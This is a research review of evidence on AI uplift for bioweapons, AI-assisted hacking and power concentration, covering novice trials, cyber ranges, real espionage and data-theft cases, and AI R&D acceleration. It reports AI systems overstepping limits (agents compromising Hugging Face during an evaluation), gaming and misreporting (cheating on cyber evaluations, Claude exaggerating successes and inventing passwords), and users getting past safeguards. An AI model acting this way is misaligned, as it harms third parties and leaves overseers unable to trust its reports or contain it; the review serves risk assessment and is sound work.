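The clearest evidence of large uplift comes from tests on problems people can solve at a desk. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems, such as explaining why a virology experiment had gone wrong. Ten of the novices had no scientific background and worked through many problems, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could consult several models and compare their answers.

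Zhang and colleagues report that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, so AI users still got most of the answers wrong. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was between three and four times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while expert virologists scored 22%. AI users beat the experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

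On many of the sets, the models alone did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Safeguards seem to have made little difference, because about 90% of the AI users showed no sign of trouble getting past them.

One problem set, a long virology design task, gave a result much like the laboratory trial's, with the internet group scoring 58% and the AI group 53%. The organizers suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper removed most of AI's advantage, since finding the paper is a large part of the work. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the comparison is poor.

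Both trials used AI from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so a difference between generations of AI can't explain why the results are so far apart. One trial counted correct answers, which a person can copy from a screen, while the other counted successful lab work, which requires keeping cells alive for weeks without contaminating them.

Other trials follow roughly the same pattern. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a very small hands-on trial in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, some with help from OpenAI's o1 model. Most of the rest have involved only written work. RAND and OpenAI each ran a planning trial in 2024, the biologist Kevin Esvelt ran one in 2025, and Anthropic has run several for its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models.

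| Trial | People | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Novices, students and experts | Plan an attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Answer questions about creating a threat | Not significant; accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students |
| Esvelt, 2025 | Biologists with graduate training | Predict the effects of an unfamiliar danger | Slightly worse, not significant |
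| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Biologists with doctorates | Plan the reconstruction of a virus | Scores about twice as high |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Biologists with doctorates | Plan virology work | Average score 0.64 against 0.37, significant |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Solve problems on a computer | About 17% correct against 5%, significant |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory work | Slightly better, not significant |
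| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished against 6.6%, not significant |

Early planning trials found that AI helped little, but later ones with better models found that it helped a lot. The laboratory trials found little benefit, though the only large one used models from mid-2025. No published trial appears to have compared how trained biologists perform in a laboratory with and without AI.

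### Newer models

Developers have kept testing their models on biology, but mostly without a laboratory and often without a control group. The trial of Claude Mythos Preview is one of the better ones. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's system card, participants' plans averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Users of Opus 4.6 did worse than users of Opus 4.5, which suggests that the measure is noisy or that a better model doesn't always help people more.

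Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, by pairing six biologists with people skilled at using AI and asking each pair to design a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but six pairs is a very small sample. Even if specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five.

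The graders in this exercise estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The pairs took 16 hours. But every pair had the model, so the time saved is an expert estimate rather than a measured comparison with a group working without AI. In a separate exercise, five teams of three planned a biological catastrophe with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers who stress-tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

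In November, Anthropic repeated the graders' estimate for Claude Mythos 5.2, using different tasks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's estimate that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another recent model. No plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model remains below its higher threshold for biological risk, but doubts that this method would give warning before a model overcame the weaknesses in these plans.

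The OpenAI evaluations of GPT-6.2 that Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* are capability tests. In one, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments, and in another it carries out simulated laboratory work. The tests show that the model knows a lot of biology, but Active Site's result is a good reason not to treat high scores as evidence of uplift.

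Laboratory trials will probably always lag behind the models. In a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, a co-author of the Active Site trial estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running, and the paper came out nearly six months after the last session. The co-author proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. Adding another model costs little once the participants are in place, but it is harder to find people who can run a trial well.

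### From uplift to an epidemic

A person who completes a laboratory task with AI is still far from killing anyone. An attacker would have to complete a series of steps to cause a catastrophe, and the trials test only some of them.

1. Someone wants to cause mass death and chooses disease as the means. Uplift trials don't measure intent.
2. They make a plan that could work. Planning trials test this. AI improves the plans, but graders still find serious gaps in them.
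3. They obtain materials and somewhere to work. Active Site provided both, so its trial left this step out. Developers run capability tests on one part of it, getting past the checks that suppliers of synthetic DNA make.
4. They do the laboratory work. The trials test pieces of this with harmless substitutes. Active Site's participants did the tasks separately, some in simplified form, and never had to combine them into one project.
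5. They produce the agent in quantity. No public trial has tested this.
6. They release it, and it spreads. This has appeared only in planning exercises. Anthropic's teams said that Claude Mythos 5 helped them most with this step and least with acquisition and production.
7. Doctors and governments fail to contain it. Vitalik Buterin's estimate of what cleaner air and early warning could achieve bears on this step, but it is arithmetic rather than an experiment.

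An attacker has to succeed at every step, so better laboratory technique won't help if suppliers refuse to sell to them. AI could also make a later step harder, for instance by speeding up vaccine development.

Researchers have measurements for steps 2 and 4 of the biological chain, but not for any coup scenario. For steps 1, 5 and 6, the case for a catastrophe rests on history, expert opinion and plausible stories, and so do the coup scenarios.

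Aidan Peppin and colleagues, a group led from the AI company Cohere, raised a similar complaint in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They argued that anyone who claims AI increases biological risk needs a sound threat model, or account of how the harm would happen, and a reliable way to test it. They examined two threat models, one in which chatbots give attackers information and help them plan, and another in which specialized biological software helps them design something new. They judged the research on both immature and often speculative, and concluded that the AI of the time posed no immediate risk.

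The first account assumes that a lack of information holds attackers back. When Peppin and colleagues wrote, chatbots had not clearly outperformed the internet even as a source of information. Zhang and colleagues have since found a large advantage for chatbots, so that part of the criticism is out of date. But knowing more may not be enough. The Active Site trial gives some support to this doubt, though Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis weakens that support by attributing many of the failures to bad information.

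### Novices or experts

Most of these trials recruited novices, because there are so many of them. If AI could turn even a tiny fraction of the public into competent virologists, the number of people able to build a weapon would rise sharply. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defense. Tacit knowledge is the know-how that people pick up through practice and can't easily write down.

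Other researchers think trained people matter more than novices. A biologist who has the manual skills but lacks one piece of specialist knowledge needs much less help than a philosophy student, and AI is good at supplying specialist knowledge. On this view, experts will become dangerous first, and trials with novices will reveal the danger too late. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers.

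The data slightly favor the second view. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, accuracy rose more than three times as much for biologists with doctorates as for students, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic noticed in its chemistry tests that Claude Mythos 5 was more helpful to users who knew more. Hong and colleagues, however, found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped people grow cells. Since all their participants were near-beginners, the study could hardly have detected a difference between beginners and experts.

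The risk AI adds depends on how many people it helps as well as how skilled they are. Suppose AI gives 100,000 novices, who previously had no chance of being able to build a weapon, a 1 in 10,000 chance each. That adds ten capable people on average. Raising the chance for each of 100 experts from 10% to 20% also adds ten. A trial of 153 novices could not detect the first change, while a trial with a few dozen experts might detect the second. This is a good practical reason to test experts, whichever group turns out to be more dangerous.

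The METR post calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now, and explains why they will be harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, and success at original research is hard to define, whereas anyone can check whether a participant followed an established procedure. The research would also need closer oversight, because an expert team that succeeded might have discovered something dangerous.

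### Forecasts that met results

Before it had its results, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect forecasts of them. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

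Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% success without AI and 16% with it. Virologists did worst, with 30% and 40%, apparently because they had forgotten how hard their work is for beginners. But the virologists' medians imply that AI would raise success by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. By that measure, the virologists were less wrong about AI's effect, though there were only 17 of them, so this could easily be chance.

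In an earlier study by the same institute, most participants made the opposite error and underestimated how soon AI would improve. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but o3 already did when the institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025.

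Experts therefore underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. Both errors would make sense if they had assumed that a model that could beat virologists on a test could also guide a novice through the laboratory work.

The condition attached to the 1.5% estimate came true, so anyone who held to it should have raised their estimate of the risk fivefold. But when Parry and colleagues asked a similar question later in 2025, the median was again 0.3%. This suggests that people's predictions of what they would believe if AI gained a capability are a poor guide to what they will believe once it has. It doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the two groups of respondents were different and the second question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

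Parry and colleagues then told 65 of the forecasters how the trial had turned out. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group finished and only 5% of the internet group did. In that case, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7%, compared with the original 0.3%.

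So in the forecasters' judgment, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk of a major outbreak. The increase in risk is smaller than the uplift partly because of the other steps in the chain, and partly because the question covered accidents as well as attacks. If half of the original 0.3% came from laboratory accidents, and AI didn't affect those, the risk from deliberate attacks would have risen nearly fourfold, from 0.15% to 0.55%.

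The 2025 study also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original estimate, if models were also protected against attempts to trick them and DNA suppliers were legally required to screen customers and orders. These figures are only expert opinion, and what happens in 2028 will barely test them, because a year without an epidemic would be consistent with a forecast of either 0.3% or 1.5%.

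A repeat of the Active Site trial could provide a test sooner. The forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of an AI group would finish in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models avoid the old mistakes, which suggests that those numbers may be too low. But if the forecasters are right about 2026, a trial of the same size would almost certainly find no significant difference again, because only about five of the 77 people in the AI group would finish.

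## Tests and recorded cases of AI-assisted hacking

Researchers can test AI's hacking ability more realistically than its help with biology. A practice network can run the same kinds of software as a real company's, and a model can attack it on its own. Breaking into that network is therefore much closer to the actual harm than answering a virology question well. Real attacks also leave records on victims' computers, on the attackers' servers and in AI companies' logs.

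Uplift trials with human participants are rarer in hacking than in biology. This shortage matters most for the recorded attacks, because logs can show how much of the work the AI did but not what the same hackers would have achieved without it.

### Practice networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

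OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did almost as well within weeks. It finished in 2 of 10 attempts according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10. It also took over Cooling Tower, a second network built around the computers that run industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models could easily differ by three successes, so the average number of steps completed is a better guide to progress.

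That average has kept rising. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the strongest US models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps. The two best finished all 32 in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, averaged 17 steps and finished once.

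Kimi K3's single success matters because Moonshot planned to release the model with open weights, so that anyone could download and run it. The developer of such a model can't watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models from earlier in 2026 performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. An attempt on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, one of the two open-weight models, and about $85 with the Claude model that got equally far.

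AISI measures the trend with a separate collection of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. In February 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 had been 4.7 months. The length would nearly triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second.

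Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but the tasks are too easy to measure by how much. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

Many real networks are harder to attack than AISI's. The practice networks have no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, a model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers have made sure that an attack can succeed. AISI therefore concludes only that the best models can take over small, weakly defended networks that someone has already given them access to. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may overstate the models' skill. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another set of practice networks, AI systems completed some realistic attacks, but their results varied from run to run, and they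 fell for decoys and left signs that defenders could notice.

The evidence about well-protected targets is mixed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, agreed that the model could endanger real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The testers may have meant different things by "hardened", and breaking one program is also a smaller task than attacking a whole organization. In Irregular's tests, Astra's average success at avoiding detection was 52%, compared with 51% for its predecessor, while success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85%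 to 100%.

An accident provided some evidence that these skills work against real targets outside the laboratory. AI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterward. No malicious user had asked for the attack, so it was a failure of alignment and containment rather than misuse.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

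A hacker who attacks through a software flaw has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. AI may improve at these two jobs at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence on how well Mythos Preview does each.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of test problems into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about as high as the trend since early 2025 would predict for a model released seven months later, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

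Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, and there was no good public test of finding them in source code. Epoch AI looked instead at how many serious flaws 21 well-known organizations recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and more searching with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Separating the effect of the new model from the effect of more searching would require giving an older model the same code and budget.

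The startup AISLE says that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview. This evidence is limited because recognizing a flaw that someone has already found may be much easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI also cites curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. However, curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

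Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main practical advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious. This saves the people who check its findings a lot of time. Its advance in writing exploits may matter more to an attacker, because many organizations are slow to fix flaws that are already public.

### What hackers have done with AI

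The best-known case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

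The group stole data, but Anthropic doesn't name the victims or say how much they lost. The account relies on the company's own records, so outsiders can't easily check it. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but that figure doesn't measure uplift, because a well-funded state group might have made the same break-ins with human staff, only more slowly. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

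The evidence is better for a theft from nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, because investigators recovered material from the attacker's servers. Check Point Research (2026) reports that the attacker gave 1,088 instructions and the AI carried out 5,317 commands, or about five for each instruction. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code accounted for about 75% of the commands sent to government computers.

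The stolen data included tax, vehicle and patient records. Live Science reports 195 million identities, which can't be a count of living residents because Mexico has about 130 million people. Live Science also describes the attackers as a small group, while the other two outlets report a single attacker.

All three draw on a single investigation by the security company Gambit Security, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI confirmed part of the story. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it banned the attacker's accounts and that its tools refused the forbidden requests. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence from the servers, which indicates that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analyzed the stolen data, unless OpenAI was referring only to other requests.

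The best-corroborated case is a Russian spying campaign that two companies investigated using different kinds of evidence. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a continuing operation against hotel guests and other travelers. It attributed the operation to part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and said that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations.

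Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes what appears to be the same group, based on records of the group's use of Claude. The hackers used AI at every stage, including to rebuild their tools automatically whenever security software detected them. They targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took hundreds of gigabytes of data, including designs for a drone's vision system. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The two investigations weren't fully independent, since Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help. But Microsoft can observe attacks on its own customers, so the evidence doesn't come from the AI developer alone.

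Anthropic's September report contains several more cases, and the table below includes three of them. The table's fourth case comes from Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*.

| Who | What the AI did | Harm | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Nearly all the work in one theft, which reached about 200 organizations through a shared software supplier | Customer data taken; in another theft, more than a terabyte, including millions of payment card records | Anthropic |
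| Chinese-speaking group that included two computing undergraduates | Searched for software flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible new ones in a month | Student data and citizens' personal records taken | Anthropic |
| One French-speaking political activist | Helped write the attack tools and ran other AI agents | About 140,000 records taken, including people's political opinions | Anthropic |
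| Suspected ransomware operator | Assisted during break-ins | Six organizations broken into in June 2026 | Gambit Security, as reported by Help Net Security |

Anthropic argues that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. The activist's campaign and the Mexican theft give this some support, because very few people did what would once have taken a team. The undergraduates are a poorer example. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. AI adds to the skills such people already have, so their case is weak evidence of what a complete beginner could do. Anthropic also describes uplift in speed, scale and depth, but it has no control group, so these are investigators' judgments rather than measurements.

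The cases can't show how common such attacks are either, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found hackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of attacks. That analysis covered only the banned accounts with enough detail to study. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no trace in any AI company's logs, so the records probably miss some of the most careful attackers.

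The hackers in the September report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable or Mythos models. The recorded harm therefore came from weaker models than the best ones tested. This could mean that safeguards and restricted access are working, or that attackers haven't yet moved to the stronger models.

### From theft to catastrophe

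The harms in these cases were all spying, theft or extortion. None of the accounts reports a death, and no AI-assisted hack appears to have caused mass casualties. The closest thing to a physical threat came from suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers. Anthropic doesn't report that they did so.

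The lack of deaths is only mildly reassuring, because these hackers had little reason to kill anyone. Spies want to stay hidden, and extortionists need victims who can still pay. A group that wanted to shut down hospitals or a power grid might use similar skills. But attacking industrial systems often requires specialist knowledge, and a successful break-in doesn't guarantee lasting damage. The AISI exercise closest to such an attack, Cooling Tower, has no defenders and no one to repair the equipment.

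Tests on practice networks give evidence about how likely an attack is to succeed, and records of real cases give a partial view of who is attacking and how often. But all the observed damage is far below a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one has to extrapolate from thefts, much as someone who predicts an automated coup has to extrapolate from coups by human soldiers.

Defenders can use the same models, which makes the extrapolation even harder. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested this by putting AI defenders into practice networks. AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100% of the time without the defenders, depending on the network and the model, and 0 to 55% of the time with them. Epoch AI also cites a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks that the newest models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

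These results support Vitalik Buterin's argument that defenders with comparable AI could hold off a powerful attacker. They also show that the argument depends on defenders getting good models at least as early as attackers do, and then having time to repair their systems. Axios judged that GPT-5.5 had shortened the head start that defenders expected after Mythos Preview. Open-weight models, only 4 to 7 months behind on AISI's tests, shorten it further. A software company may fix a flaw within days, but a hospital that installs the fix a year later remains exposed until then.

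### One measurement, two risks

Hacking is also one route to a coup, so tests of hacking ability provide evidence about power concentration as well as misuse. A model that can take over a company network has one of the abilities that a coup by hacking would require. Researchers can therefore test part of both risks on current models, which weakens the contrast in evidence behind the objection to power-concentration scenarios.

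The evidence is even weaker for a coup than for theft. A plotter would have to break into many military systems unnoticed. AISI's test networks are small and undefended, and Irregular found almost no improvement in Astra's ability to avoid detection. Hacking tests are also not very relevant to a president whose robot army already obeys orders, since the president would not need to hack it.

The same score can also mean different things for the two risks. Misuse depends mostly on how capable the widely available models are, while a coup by hacking depends more on how far the plotter's model is ahead of the defenders'. If the next open-weight model took over The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, misuse would become more likely, but a small group would find it harder to keep that ability to itself. If a company secretly trained a model far better than any other, the risk of a coup could rise without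 ordinary criminals becoming more dangerous.

Tests of hacking ability are most useful for judging coup risk when they compare models and record who can use each one. AISI's comparison of open and closed models does part of this, although it was meant to tell defenders how long they had to prepare. It covers only models that developers have released or let AISI test, so a plotter who secretly had a better model would have a longer lead than the comparison suggests.

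## Tests of the abilities a power grab would need

Hacking is only one of the abilities that a power grab might need. Researchers can test these abilities separately without staging a coup, just as biologists test parts of the chain that leads to a pandemic, such as planning and laboratory work, without starting one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who listed the critical abilities in their work for Forethought, think that once AI can automate AI research, the others might all arrive at about the same time.

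The ability to do AI research therefore matters most in the scenarios that need a runaway lead, such as the secret robot army. It has also been measured more than the other abilities.

### Choosing experiments

AI research involves writing and running code, but also judging what to try, which researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of taste, the ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them after someone else has set the problem.

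Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks that resemble work at a leading AI company, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test proposed experiments, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time. They also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task with the same time limits and coding assistant, but without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt on each task was the baseline.

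Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, a model would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert 40 hours. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

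The same experiments show much slower progress if you ignore computing time and compare only the final results. By that measure, the models' scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Models have recently become much quicker at reaching a good answer, but their best answers are improving no faster than before. Speed matters more to a company that is short of computing power, while the quality of the best answers matters more to one that is short of good ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn also warn that they chose tasks with clear scores and quick feedback, which may make progress look faster than it would on messier problems.

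Models do worse when they have to judge or choose the problem itself. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, from August 2026, a model sees 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models found the right broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests treat human choices as correct, so a model with good but unfashionable ideas would score badly.

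*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### How much faster one company is moving

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR sent a small team into Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, because a benchmark can't measure how much AI speeds up a real company. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including scores for models Anthropic had not released.

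METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's main capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

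METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at the company described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

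Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but the removal leaves readers relying on METR's judgment. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay for the work. It offered a job to one member of the team, who declined, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

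Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased internal models make that reading hard to defend. This matters for power concentration because a group pulling ahead in secret would keep such models to itself, and tests of public models would miss the change.

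If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, makes a rough estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026):

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. Growth in compute hasn't accelerated, so software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
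2. Better software depends on researchers' labor and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the labor speed-up needed to keep up the pace might be about ten.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, which is different from having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which fits, but the calculation depends heavily on the second step. If labor counted for two-thirds of software progress instead of half, the range at that step would be roughly three to five.

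Anthropic states that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, another METR employee, calculates from this figure that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa, 2026). The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

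### Whether a faster company gets away from the rest

In Tom Davidson's argument, a runaway lead requires three years of progress in four months, or nine times the normal pace. METR found about twice the normal pace. At that rate, a company four months ahead of its rivals would have a lead worth about eight months of normal progress, which would be useful but far short of three years.

The lead also grows only if competitors don't speed up too. The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026, the company reported no significant acceleration of its own AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed an unusually good score for one model, Gemini 4 Argon,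 to more compute and organizational investment.

Yet in an interview that The News International published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains. The October account deserves more weight because it gives measurements, and because the head of an AI company has a reason to say the company is keeping up. But the interview may describe newer work.

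If Google DeepMind's October account and METR's estimate are both right, Anthropic may be widening its lead over at least one major rival. If Kavukcuoglu is right, the two companies may be speeding up together, and neither would necessarily gain a larger lead.

### Forecasts built on the measurement

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had barely changed its forecasts. The group changed them sharply five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is, roughly, AI so capable that a company would choose it with no human researchers over the world's best human team with no AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able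 to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

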